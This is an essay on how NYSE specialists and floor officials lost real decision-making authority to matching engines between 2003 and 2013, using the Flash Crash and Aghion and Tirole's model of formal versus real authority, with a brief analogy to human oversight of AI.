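# Do human supervisors keep real authority once machines match them? The record of the exchanges

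## The trading floor, its supervisors and the difference between formal and real authority

A stock exchange is an organised market in which members buy and sell company shares, for clients or for themselves. For most of their history, exchanges had a floor where traders called out prices and agreed deals by voice, and some of those traders also had to keep the market in order. From the 1980s onward, exchanges replaced voice trading with matching engines, computer programs that pair buy and sell orders by fixed rules, and most then closed their floors. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated its trading but kept people on its floor with powers over the machine. Market makers there can set prices, and officials can halt or cancel trades. Trading firms also employ staff who can switch an algorithm off.

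Anyone who supervises a capable machine, including the people who now oversee AI systems, faces the question of whether they still decide anything. Exchanges have decades of experience with this question. Judging how much authority their supervisors kept requires knowing what authority they started with, and the best place to look is the NYSE floor of about 2003, shortly before automation.

### One order, about 2003

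The exchange assigned each listed stock to a single dealer, called the specialist, who ran the market in it from a fixed counter called the post. *In the Matter of David A. Finnerty* (2009), a ruling by a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, describes how a post worked between 1999 and mid-2003. The specialist stood outside the counter, and the clerks stood behind it at an electronic workstation called the Display Book. Its screen showed the order book, which listed the unfilled buy and sell orders for the stock with their prices and sizes. The screen faced away from the brokers in front of the post.

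Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 50,000 shares of a company that trades near $100. Its brokerage firm telephones the order to a booth at the edge of the floor. Staff there page a floor broker, who gets the details from a floor telephone and walks to the post. *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) described this routine a decade earlier. It took a lot of labour, so firms reserved it for orders that needed care. Small orders went by wire straight to the Display Book. In 1992 about 75 percent of orders came by wire, but they made up only 28 percent of the shares traded.

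At the specialist's post, a broker may talk to the specialist before trading. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) report watching a broker with a large buy order describe it to the specialist instead of handing it over. The specialist replied, "I think it's a little heavy," meaning that many other buyers were already waiting and the broker might do better later. People on the floor called this "giving looks". The specialist revealed enough of the order book to help a broker time an order, but not so much that it exposed another client.

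The specialist is holding a small electronic order to buy at $100.29 and another to sell at $100.30, and then announces both so that the brokers can offer something better: "twenty-nine for a thousand, a thousand at thirty." The specialist leaves out the hundred dollars because everyone knows it. On the floor, "sold" means a trade at the bid and "take 'em" means a trade at the offer. If the pension fund's broker sells at the bid, the first 1,000 shares go for $100.29 and 49,000 remain.

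A clerk enters the result, within five seconds for an electronic order and more slowly for one from the crowd. The Display Book is frozen while the clerk does this, so new orders do not appear on the screen and waiting orders cannot be cancelled. The price then goes out on the public tape, and a report goes back to the firms on each side.

This was continuous trading, in which each order trades as soon as a counterpart exists. At the open and the close, the specialist instead ran an auction, collecting orders and filling them together at one price. The NYSE blurred this distinction by describing its whole method as an auction market. In both kinds of trading, a person did most of the pairing. According to an April 2005 trade handbook account from Mondo Visione, orders on the Display Book mostly did not execute automatically; the specialist controlled their execution by hand.

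### What the specialist could do, and what the specialist owed

The specialist had the most discretion at the open. Mondo Visione describes the specialist picking a "fair" price that would clear all the market orders, meaning orders to trade at whatever price is available. That discretion depended on how many orders were in the book, how much the specialist's own firm was willing to trade, and whether the specialist could find other traders. Since about 1982 a computer service had stored the opening orders and shown the imbalance between buyers and sellers, but the specialist still chose the price.

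Specialists also controlled the pace of trading. One former specialist acted out for Beunza and Millo how to handle several anxious sellers at once by calming them down, asking each what they needed to do, letting a hundred shares go at a time and looking for buyers at various prices. Another called it "slowing the transacting, preserving the flow". This made sense because a buyer for a large block may exist but not have arrived yet. Freezing the Display Book also slowed trading, and Beunza and Millo report that specialists did it routinely.

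A specialist could also trade for the firm's own account, buying when many others were selling and selling when many were buying. Under NYSE rules, however, only a floor official could halt trading, so Edelen and Gervais (2001), in *The Role of Trading Halts in Monitoring a Specialist Market*, write that a specialist "solicits" a halt. Floor officials were exchange members, and the NYSE traced their power to its board of directors in a 2020 rule filing. Under the rules of early 1993, as Hasbrouck and colleagues give them, an official could approve a halt for a large imbalance of orders, pending news or news just released. An official also had to approve any trade priced a set distance from the last one: a dollar for stocks under $20 and two dollars for the rest.

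The SEC's *In the Matter of Fleet Specialist, Inc*, a settlement order of 2004, describes the duties that came with the specialist's powers. The specialist had an "affirmative obligation" to step in and offset gaps between supply and demand, and a "negative obligation" to stay out whenever customers' orders could meet each other. Both obligations served a "fair and orderly" market, where fair meant free of manipulation and of undue advantage to anyone, and orderly meant reliable trading without unreasonable jumps in price.

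Some specialists broke the second duty for years. The SEC found that Fleet's specialists had cost customers about $38 million between 1999 and 2003 by trading where they should have matched. In one case a customer's order to buy 1,300 Johnson & Johnson shares was waiting while sell orders for 3,400 came in. The specialist bought all 3,400 at $59.42, then sold 800 of them to the waiting buyer at $59.46, for a riskless profit of $32. (Fleet settled without admitting or denying the findings. In the Finnerty case the judge found that eight other specialists had broken exchange rules in similar ways but cleared them of fraud.)

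Edelen and Gervais offer a simple model of why an exchange has to police its specialists. A specialist earns *a* in a period by quoting conservatively and 2*a* by gouging. Each specialist who gouges also drives customers away from the whole exchange, at a total cost *c* split equally among all *N* specialists. The model assumes that *c*/*N* < *a* and 2*a* < *c*. Suppose there are ten specialists, *a* = 100 and *c* = 300. A lone gouger collects 200 and bears 30 of the cost, which leaves 170, compared with 100 for quoting conservatively. If all ten gouge, each collects 200, bears 300 and loses 100. Specialists as a group therefore want monitoring, but it works only while the exchange can tell a bad quote from a justified one. Edelen and Gervais argue that trading halts occur when the exchange can't tell them apart. In their NYSE data, statistical estimates of how far a trade should move the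 price became much less precise just before halts, and neither volatility nor volume fully accounted for the change.

Only the floor official could stop trading, but that finding means the official had to rule on the request when an outsider was least able to judge the specialist.

### Who decides when one side knows more

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people can hold each kind. In their example, executives often rubber-stamp the projects that a company's divisions propose.

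In their explanation, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but holds back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, because overruling someone without that knowledge may well make matters worse. The better-informed person therefore tends to decide in practice, even without formal authority.

In the model, the two must choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. If she is informed she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she approves what he proposes. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

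*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Being informed is thus worth (1 − *e*α)*B* more to her than being uninformed. If *B* is 100 and α is 0.8, her own knowledge is worth 60 when the subordinate is informed half the time and 24 when he is informed 95 percent of the time. The more often he is informed, the less reason she has to inform herself, and if she does not, she approves whatever he proposes.

Aghion and Tirole name other conditions that weaken a superior's control. Two are urgency and overload, which leaves her with too many decisions to study each one. They also consider a superior who lets work start without approval and can stop it later, at some loss. She will stop it only when letting it continue would cause a greater loss. A trading halt is a power of this kind, and by this logic a sensible official would use it rarely.

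The model describes a boss and an employee, so it needs care when applied to machines. The employee works harder when the boss interferes less, and much of the paper weighs that gain in initiative against the loss of control. A matching engine has no initiative to encourage. Aghion and Tirole also point out that a superior without information is not always helpless. If she would rather have no project than a bad one, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules the bad one out. The argument about information still applies to machines, though, since it requires only that one side know more and that overruling it blindly be risky.

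Specialists were overloaded before the matching engine took over. As electronic orders multiplied between 1999 and 2003, they could no longer announce and cross every one. Clerks at the screens entered trades on their own within limits the specialists had set, while the specialists kept formal authority over those trades.

### A test for supervisors

The later sections apply a test based on these ideas to each power in turn. A supervisor has real authority only if all of the following hold.

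- The supervisor can see what matters to the decision, while there is still a decision to make.
- The supervisor has the skill to judge what the machine is doing and to pick something better.
- There is time to act before the outcome is fixed.
- The supervisor is free to say no, without a rule that forbids it or a penalty that makes it unthinkable.
- There is a record of interventions that changed outcomes.

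The last item is evidence of real authority, while the others are components of it, and it is the hardest to interpret. A veto that nobody uses may be useless, or it may work by deterrence, as when a specialist avoids an extreme price because an official would have to approve it. Deterrence should change how other people behave, and without any sign of that change there is no reason to credit the supervisor with it.

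The specialist of 2003 passes the test for real authority. Specialists could see an order book that the crowd could not, and many had learned to judge it during a long apprenticeship as backup and front-line clerks. They could slow the market down and refuse to be hurried. They also changed outcomes. The Fleet case contains thousands of examples, most of them bad for customers, but the test measures only whether authority was real, not whether it was used well.

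When machines take over the work, one of three things can happen to a supervisor's authority. It may survive, so that outcomes still depend on the supervisor's decisions. The supervisor may keep the right to intervene, and perhaps the screen and the time to do so, but lose the skill to judge when to intervene after years without practice. Or the role may become nominal, so that the supervisor holds the title but changes nothing, because the machine is too fast, the view is too poor or the consequences of refusing are too serious. Loss of skill can lead to a nominal role, but the two should be distinguished because practice might restore a lost skill but would not help someone who has only three milliseconds to act.

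### Which floors closed and which survived

Most exchanges never had to find out, because they sent the supervisors home along with everyone else.

- In London, the deregulation of October 1986, known as Big Bang, let firms deal in shares by screen and telephone, and within months they had left the floor.
- In Paris, the exchange moved its shares from the floor to an electronic system over the late 1980s.
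- In Toronto, the stock exchange closed its floor in April 1997.
- In Chicago, CME Group closed most of its futures pits in July 2015. In 2021 it decided not to reopen most of those it had shut during the pandemic.

The NYSE floor is still open, though with far fewer brokers. The exchange's daily advisory of 19 November 2026 went out "direct from the trading floor". The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) puts the number of floor brokers at a few hundred by early 2020, down from about 2,000 a few decades earlier. The exchange closed the floor in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and ran entirely on electronic trading until it reopened the floor on 26 May. Researchers have since used the closure to measure what the floor contributes.

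Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, also still has a trading floor. In early December it announced a new centre for the floor's visitors, according to Traders Magazine's *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience with Opening of New Customer Experience* (2026).

The London Metal Exchange's ring, a circle of red leather benches where dealers shout prices for copper, nickel and other metals, has come closer to closing for good. The exchange shut it in March 2020 and proposed making the closure permanent. It dropped the plan in 2021 but, according to AgWeb's *LME to Reopen Iconic Trading Floor, But Says Electronic Trading is Future*, still expected the future to be electronic. When Société Générale withdrew in August 2024, Reuters' *LME open-outcry trade lives on as SocGen quit sparks no rush* (2024) reported that membership was nearing the level at which the exchange would suspend the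 ring. AFP's *Landlines and leather benches* (2025) reported that the ring was still trading in April 2025, and it probably still is in late 2026.

These survivors are not a random sample, and the bias could run in either direction. A floor may have lasted because human judgment was worth more there than elsewhere, in which case the survivors would make human supervisors in general look more useful than they are. Or it may have lasted for reasons unrelated to judgment. An analyst at one of the ring's dealing firms told FOW (2025), a trade publication, that the metal exchange had reduced its dependence on the ring, "but not completely due to member backlash". The NYSE floor brought publicity. By 2003, Beunza and Millo note, 55 international networks broadcast from it, and the opening bell was part of the exchange's brand. A floor kept for its members or for television could have supervisors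 with only nominal authority for decades without anybody needing to notice. So a floor's survival is no evidence that the people on it still decide anything. The NYSE is the most useful case because we can compare the same exchange, and often the same jobs, before and after the machine took over.

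## How specialists lost control of continuous trading, 2003 to 2008

In 2003 a specialist or a clerk still executed most orders at the NYSE. By the end of 2008 the matching engine paired orders all day, and the exchange had abolished the specialist's job.

Specialists had lost some control earlier. From 2000, customers could have orders of up to 1,099 shares executed automatically if they named a price and waited 30 seconds between orders. In January 2002 the exchange began showing the order book to traders off the floor, at first updating it every ten seconds. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) dates the noticeable decline of floor trading from about then.

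In early 2003 specialists lost the job of publishing the quote, the pair of prices at which the exchange stands ready to buy and sell. They had done this by hand, but software called Autoquote now updated the quote whenever the order book changed. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used the gradual rollout as a natural experiment in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* and found that the gap between the two prices narrowed, especially for large companies. The rulebook still made the specialist responsible for collecting all bids and offers, finding the best ones and publishing them. The exchange set out those duties in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) and noted in a footnote that Autoquote now performed them.

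### The cases against the specialist firms

The regulators' case against the specialists began in 2003. In March 2004 five firms agreed to pay $241.8 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 2004). The other two firms on the floor settled that July. The SEC's order against the exchange itself, *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), put the harm to customers at all seven firms at more than $158 million over five years.

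One of the five, LaBranche, ran the market in about 577 stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of LaBranche & Co. LLC* (2004) reconstructs eight seconds of its trading in Nokia on 9 October 2002. As at Fleet, the specialist traded between customers' orders that could have been matched with each other, buying at $13.02 and selling to the waiting buyers at $13.05, for a profit of $225. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because trading between two orders usually took several more keystrokes than the two needed to pair them.

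The exchange had barely monitored specialists for trading ahead of customers. Its surveillance system flagged a trade only if the customer's order had been on the screen for 90 seconds, a threshold later cut to 60. Until June 2002, analysts generally checked each firm on one random day a month. The system still produced close to 4,000 alerts between 1999 and 2002, and analysts referred about 200 for investigation. In January 2000, the exchange fined LaBranche $1,000 for eighteen violations.

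Specialists were also criticized for "freezing" the Display Book to hold up electronic orders. Investors who sued the firms described freezing as a way to trade for the firm's account first and deal with the public's orders afterwards, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Specialists, however, told Beunza and Millo that they froze the book to hold the price still, because an auction is supposed to gather every order before the price moves and nobody can finish one while small electronic orders keep moving it.

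Beunza and Millo seem to be mistaken in calling freezing one of three key charges in the SEC's case. The LaBranche order has three categories: stepping between customers, trading ahead of them, and trading ahead of orders that then went unfilled. The SEC mentions freezing only in passing, when it notes that the exchange admonished the firm in February 2003 for freezing the book for more than two minutes at a time.

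Both explanations may be true of different freezes. Some freezing was unavoidable because the book locked whenever a clerk entered a trade, and the specialists were right that an auction needs a stable price. But Beunza and Millo put the length of a floor auction at up to 30 seconds, and a two-minute freeze is four times that. A specialist who froze the book for a good reason also had an excellent opportunity to trade against it, and an outsider could hardly tell a legitimate freeze from a self-serving one.

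Most of the criminal cases failed. A jury convicted David Finnerty, formerly of Fleet, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Finnerty* (2008). JURIST's *Breaking securities rules not enough to prove criminal fraud* (2008) reported that the appeals judges accepted that Finnerty had knowingly broken an exchange rule and tried to cover it up, but found no proof of deception. Of the 15 people charged, two pleaded guilty and no conviction at trial survived, according to 6abc's *Court Overturns Convictions of NYSE Specialists*.

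The scandal still led the exchange to install software that blocked specialists from trading ahead of a customer unless they gave an explanation, which its regulatory staff then reviewed, according to the exchange's account in Investment Executive's *Former NYSE specialist members charged with securities fraud*. Specialists now had to justify an exception before trading, whereas previously an analyst might have objected months after the trade.

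The floor also lost its protector when Richard Grasso, the exchange's chairman, resigned in 2003 after an outcry over his $190 million pay package. John Thain, who came from Goldman Sachs in 2004 to run the exchange, favoured electronic trading. Under him, the company bought an electronic exchange and then merged with a European one. According to Beunza and Millo, these deals reduced the floor's share of the company's revenue to about a tenth.

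### One second against thirty

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation National Market System (Regulation NMS), which linked the American exchanges so that an order would go to whichever one displayed the best price. The commission made this rule itself, although Beunza and Millo credit Congress.

Hendershott and Moulton explain that the rule protected a better price only in a "fast" market, one that executed orders automatically at the price it displayed. Suppose the NYSE bids $20.02 for a share and a rival exchange bids $20.00. A broker may not sell at the rival for two cents less if the NYSE's bid is automatic, but may do so if a specialist has to approve the trade by hand. Brokers could therefore easily have bypassed the best prices of an exchange that kept its auctions running all day.

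Beunza and Millo write that from 2007 an exchange had to respond to an incoming order within a second. People on the floor could take 30 seconds to hold an auction.

### The Hybrid Market of 2006 and 2007

Thain kept the floor and ran a matching engine alongside it, under the name Hybrid Market. The SEC approved the plan in March 2006 after receiving 43 comment letters (Federal Register, 2006). WatersTechnology's *NYSE Hybrid Shrinks Turnaround Time* reported that the preliminary phase cut the average order time from 14 seconds to 9 and specialists' participation from 8 percent to 7.5 percent.

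The exchange introduced the main change stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. It made automatic execution the default, raised the size limit for it from 1,099 shares to one million, and removed the 30-second wait. Specialists could still trade by hand.

In practice they rarely could. Imagine a specialist in early 2007 with a broker at the post who wants to sell 20,000 shares. The screen shows a buyer for 5,000 at $20.00. The specialist tries to keep that buyer while sounding out others and looking for a price that will clear the whole amount. Meanwhile, somebody elsewhere sends an electronic order to sell 5,000, and the matching engine fills it at $20.00 in less than a second. The best remaining bid is $19.97 for a smaller amount, and the specialist has to start again. Former specialists described this problem to Beunza and Millo. One said "the order walks away from you,"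 and another said "The bid that you think you are matching has already been hit."

The matching engine kept executing the orders that the specialist was trying to gather for an auction. In the old market, specialists had avoided this conflict by freezing the book. Hybrid suspended automatic trading only while the specialist reported a trade by hand, when the specialist signalled a large imbalance (at least 10,000 shares or $200,000), or when the price crossed a liquidity replenishment point. Crossing that threshold switched the stock to manual trading, usually for no more than ten seconds. Just after the launch, automatic execution was available 98.9 percent of the time, or all but about four minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day, according to exchange figures that Hendershott and Moulton cite.

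The exchange's systems were also slow, taking 360 milliseconds to process an order while competitors took about ten. One exchange official told Beunza and Millo that the operation had been a success but the patient was dying. Customers could trade faster elsewhere, and they could no longer rely on getting a specialist's judgment at the exchange.

Specialists got their own algorithms, which could trade inside the exchange's systems. This created a legal problem, because specialists were not allowed to knowingly trade ahead of a customer, and the algorithms received customers' orders as they came in. The exchange treated a specialist as having no "knowledge" of an order that only the algorithm had received, as long as the algorithm was designed so that later orders could not influence a message it had already begun to send. Specialist firms also had to hire independent auditors to review the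 algorithms once a year.

### What the change did to trading

Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that Hybrid cut the time to execute a market order from 10 seconds to less than one. It also widened the gap between buying and selling prices, which made immediate trading more expensive. Prices became more efficient, with less random noise.

Hendershott and Moulton attribute the wider gap to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more about the stock. In their 2007 working paper, they suggest that the floor had kept this risk down because specialists and brokers dealt with one another every day. A specialist could punish a broker who had exploited private information by treating that broker worse next time, but could not do the same to the sender of an anonymous electronic order. Before Hybrid, trades between people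 on the floor carried less of this risk than purely electronic trades. Afterwards they carried more, which Hendershott and Moulton read as a breakdown of cooperation.

The working paper compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar stocks on Nasdaq, an electronic rival, before and after each NYSE stock switched to Hybrid. Among all but the smallest fifth of companies, the average cost of a round trip, measured as twice the gap between the trade price and the midpoint of the quote, rose by almost a tenth from 5.56 hundredths of a percent of the share price. Specialists' share of trading fell from 6.8 percent to 4.5 percent within about two months, and floor brokers' share fell from 8.5 percent to 6.7 percent. The working paper also found larger short-lived price swings, which seems to conflict with the published article's finding of less noise. The two versions may measure different things, and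 the later one deserves more weight.

So the floor's presence had affected what customers paid, and specialists were still changing outcomes shortly before they lost the ability to. In return, customers gained more accurate prices and faster trading, which many of them evidently wanted.

### The redesign of 2008

Duncan Niederauer replaced Thain in December 2007 and put together a team that included current and former floor traders. In November 2008 they launched a new model that replaced the specialist with the designated market maker, or DMM. The DMM would run manual auctions at the open, at the close and in unusual situations, and would trade by algorithm like other firms for the rest of the day, so people would no longer have to compete with the engine.

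DMMs gave up two things that had set specialists apart. They were no longer the responsible dealer for every order, and they lost the advance "look" at each incoming order that specialists had kept under Hybrid. In return they got more freedom to manage their own risk and a new tool for committing money in advance at a series of prices. A DMM might, for example, promise to buy 500 shares at $20.00 and another 1,000 at $19.98. The exchange's systems then used those promises to fill orders as they arrived, so the DMM still made a decision, but before knowing which orders would come.

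DMMs kept some of the specialists' duties. They had to quote at the best national price some of the time and supply capital to their stocks, though Beunza and Millo note that the quoting obligations were lighter than before.

In 2003 Beunza and Millo watched brokers stop at a designated market maker's post to talk. When they spent an hour there in 2009, no brokers came, and the market maker watched six screens. He said he used to see a run of sell orders, then a buy among them, and know in his gut that the price was about to turn. Now his algorithm bought whenever a stock moved more than three dollars from its average price.

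A market maker who chooses that rule has real authority over the firm's own trading, as any trading firm does. In 2003 the specialist also decided when and at what price other people's orders would trade, a power the DMM did not have in continuous trading.

Time to act was the first component of real authority that specialists lost. In early 2007 they still had the duty to keep a fair and orderly market and still saw incoming orders first. They also still had their skill, since they had been running auctions by hand a few months earlier. But seeing an order first is of little use to a person who needs several seconds to act on it when the order will be gone in less than one. The advance look was now mainly useful to the algorithm, and in 2008 specialists traded it away. Floor officials also lost a power in August 2007, when specialists stopped needing their approval for trades more than a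 dollar or two from the last price. It is hard to see how an official could have given that approval at the engine's speed.

### How far the floor shrank

Beunza and Millo visited the floor in 2003, before these changes. Between 2008 and 2010 they made 29 visits and interviewed 19 officials, and they returned for follow-up interviews until 2013. They also spoke to outsiders, including executives at rival exchanges and two former chief economists of the SEC. The study's great strength is that they met some of the same people before and after the change. However, they did little direct observation, mostly an hour at a time at a handful of posts and booths, and many of their interviewees depended on the floor for a living.

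They report that the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from a peak of 83 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2009. The annual figures in their tables start slightly below 83 percent.

| Year | NYSE share of trading in its listed stocks | Floor's share of NYSE volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 77.9% | 37% |
| 2005 | 76.0% | 29% |
| 2006 | 71.0% | 19% |
| 2007 | 44.3% | 11% (January to June) |
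| 2008 | 29.4% | not available |
| 2009 | 27.2% | 22% |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of the share of trading in NYSE stocks that involved the floor, which fell from about 29 percent in 2003 to about 6 percent in 2009.

Some of the participation figures in their text conflict with the table or with Hendershott and Moulton's figures. They describe a fall in the combined share of specialists and floor brokers from nearly 20 percent in 2006 to about half that in 2007, which matches the table. They then say that the new market makers "more than tripled" their share between 2007 and 2009, to 13 percent, and that brokers had a similar increase, to 6 percent. Those shares add up to 19 percent, while the table has 22. The tripling is plausible for the market makers, because Hendershott and Moulton put specialists at 4.5 percent just after Hybrid. It can't be right for the brokers,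 whom Hendershott and Moulton already had at 6.7 percent.

A bigger problem with the recovery is that Beunza and Millo label the floor's trades "human", although by 2009 designated market makers were trading by algorithm for most of the day and brokers were sending orders from handheld computers that also ran algorithms. The rise from 11 to 22 percent shows that firms on the floor had found a way to stay in business, but not that people were deciding more trades.

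### Regulation or technology

Beunza and Millo argue that the exchange automated because the law forced it to, and that cheap, fast matching technology would not have been enough. Their market-share figures partly support this. Electronic rivals had existed since 1996, yet the NYSE still had 76 percent of trading in its stocks in 2005. Its share collapsed in 2007 and 2008, after the new rule took effect. But Hybrid was introduced at nearly the same time, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of the rule from that of a badly designed response to it.

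The timing is also a problem for their view, because the exchange first filed its Hybrid plan in February 2004, more than a year before the SEC adopted Regulation NMS. The exchange may have expected the rule, but it also had its own reasons. Pastina and Labovitz (2017) recall in *The Hybrid Market* that the exchange counted the keystrokes clerks used to execute orders and found more than 45 million a day, an average of two per second for each person and seven or eight in the busiest stocks. Managers considered a larger floor and decided it would cost too much. Pastina was one of Hybrid's main architects and had reason to present it as a sensible choice, just as the floor's members had reason to blame the SEC. But the floor's share of the exchange's own volume had already fallen from 50 percent in 1999 to 29 percent in 2005, before either the rule or Hybrid took effect.

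The best evidence for Beunza and Millo is that the one-second requirement applied only from the opening bell at 9:30 to the close at 4:00. Outside those hours, the same specialists, with the same computers, went on running auctions by hand. The comparison isn't perfect, because auctions suit the open and close better, when orders have piled up and few customers expect an instant trade. Still, if technology alone had made specialists obsolete, the exchange would have had little reason to keep them for the most important prices of the day. They would probably have lost most small orders anyway as volume grew, but Regulation NMS forced the exchange to take the rest of continuous trading from them too, by a set deadline.

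## The power to stop trading and cancel trades

Once the matching engine ran continuous trading, people on the NYSE floor could trade by hand during the day only after something stopped the engine. In a fast-moving market, the engine usually stopped because the price had reached a liquidity replenishment point (LRP), a threshold introduced with the Hybrid Market. Floor officials could still halt a stock, and exchanges could still cancel trades afterwards.

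### A pause set by formula

An LRP was a distance in dollars from the recent price. After examining trading data, the exchange chose the exact value from a range that depended on the share price and the stock's average daily volume, according to a 2013 SEC notice.

Suppose a stock trades at $40 and has an LRP at $39. A large sell order arrives, and the engine fills part of it at $39.90, more at $39.60, and so on down to $39.00, where automatic trading stops. The DMM now sees how many shares are still for sale, looks for buyers and may buy some too. If enough buyers are willing to pay $39.20, the rest of the order trades at that price in a single auction, and automatic trading resumes.

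The DMM therefore had some say over the price but almost none over the timing. Except to signal a very large imbalance of orders, a DMM who sensed trouble at $39.50 could not use this mechanism until the price reached $39.00. The DMM also usually had at most ten seconds.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

LRPs had their hardest test on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Within twelve days, their staffs published a first account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They published a final report in September.

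Share prices were already falling that day because of bad news about European government debt. At about 2:32 p.m. one trader began to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The order was for 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, according to the final report. An algorithm sold them at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Heavy trading by other firms' algorithms therefore made it sell faster, even when those firms were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same trader and others had made hedges of similar size before.

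Buyers withdrew, and at 2:45:28 the matching engine at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The engine does this automatically when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders that would move the price by more than six index points. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. When trading resumed, the futures price rose.

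Individual shares took longer to recover. About 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price. The rest fell further, some to a penny. Market makers had to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times. Many used "stub quotes", prices at which they never expected to trade, such as an offer to buy at one cent. When the serious buyers left, orders to sell at any available price were filled at these quotes.

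The consulting firm Accenture is the best-known example. At 2:47:47 somebody was bidding about $30 for its shares. Seven seconds later the best bid was one cent, and seconds after that the price had recovered. Some shares sold for a penny and others for more than $30 within the same second.

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed afterwards to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent above or below the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Of those securities, 227 were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share.

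### Did the floor help?

The NYSE did not have to cancel a single trade, although about one in seven of the trades in those twenty minutes took place there. The CFTC and SEC give these figures for the largest exchanges:

| Exchange | Share of all trades, 2:40 to 3:00 | Share of cancelled trades |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 14.6% | 0% |
| NYSE Arca | 15.6% | 23.6% |
| Nasdaq | 28.8% | 59.3% |
| BATS | 16.5% | 5.3% |

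NYSE Arca is an all-electronic exchange with the same owner as the NYSE, so the contrast between the two looks like good evidence that the NYSE's trading floor helps. Beunza and Millo read it that way, arguing that people on the floor made the NYSE more resilient by working out what the orders meant and restraining opportunistic trading.

Several of their figures are wrong, however. They write that the SEC cancelled all trades more than 20 percent from the earlier price, and that exchanges without floors had to undo more than 15,000. The exchanges and FINRA chose the cut-off, it was 60 percent, and the total was over 20,000. The first error matters for their argument. A clean record under a 20 percent rule would mean that no NYSE trade had strayed even that far. Under the actual rule, a trade at half the earlier price would have left the record just as clean. (They also name Procter & Gamble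 among companies whose shares traded at absurd prices such as a penny. It was then one of the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and no exchange cancelled a trade in any of those.)

The table also compares exchanges that traded different things. The NYSE handled only the shares listed on it, and nearly 83 percent of the securities with cancelled trades were listed elsewhere. Most were ETFs listed on NYSE Arca. The floor's record looks much weaker when securities are grouped by where they were listed. Exchanges cancelled trades in 56 of the 3,277 securities listed on the NYSE, or 1.7 percent, and in 42 of the 2,946 listed on Nasdaq, or 1.4 percent. NYSE-listed shares were therefore no safer from bad trades than Nasdaq-listed ones, though the bad trades in them happened on other exchanges.

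Critics of LRPs thought the pauses might have helped cause those trades by driving selling to places where it did more damage. When an NYSE stock hit its LRP, the exchange's bids were no longer automatic and lost the protection of Regulation NMS, so a broker in a hurry could send a sell order to an exchange with hardly any buyers. Defenders replied that the pause attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC reported both views in May and said the question needed further study.

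Even if the pauses helped, the people may not have. The CFTC and SEC thought LRPs were the likely reason for the NYSE's clean record, but an LRP combined an automatic stop with a human auction. CME's pause had no human auction, and prices began to recover when it ended. CME Group's testimony credited the pause with the recovery in futures and said that shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. CME was promoting its own system, and a pause suited to one heavily traded contract might not suit thousands of shares. But BATS, which had no trading floor, also had few cancelled trades for its size. The CFTC and SEC suggest as one explanation that BATS did not refresh stub quotes.

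Much of the testimony in the floor's favour came from people at the NYSE, who were not neutral. The DMMs may well have made good decisions during those minutes, but the figures on cancelled trades can't distinguish the effect of those decisions from the effect any ten-second pause would have had.

### One set of limits for every exchange

Because orders had been diverted, the obvious remedy was to make every exchange stop at once. Within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges had proposed pausing trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes across the whole market if its price moved more than 10 percent in five minutes, as the SEC's chairman explained that May. A system called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace those pauses in April 2013.

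Limit Up-Limit Down prevents trades outside a price band. A computer takes a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and sets limits a fixed percentage above and below it. The percentage is 5 for most large companies and higher at some times of day. If the average is $40, nobody can buy or sell the stock below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $38 for 15 seconds, trading stops on every exchange for five minutes, and the exchange that lists the stock then reopens it with an auction.

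The NYSE did not want to lose its LRPs. In a filing quoted in WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, it called them "a key selling point" to investors and listed companies. It agreed to remove them only "reluctantly", according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Letter on Proposal to Amend Rule 1000 (with Barrentine Comment)*, and criticised the SEC for ending them without studying the effects. The SEC feared that several brakes on trading working at once would confuse investors. The exchange planned to end LRPs for the first group of stocks on 8 April 2013 and for the rest by 1 August (Federal Register, 2013), but revised the timetable in June.

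The SEC's position was stronger than the point about confusion suggests, because when a dozen exchanges trade the same share, one can't stop the selling by pausing alone, however good its market makers' judgment. But uniformity also meant that no exchange could act on its own knowledge of a stock.

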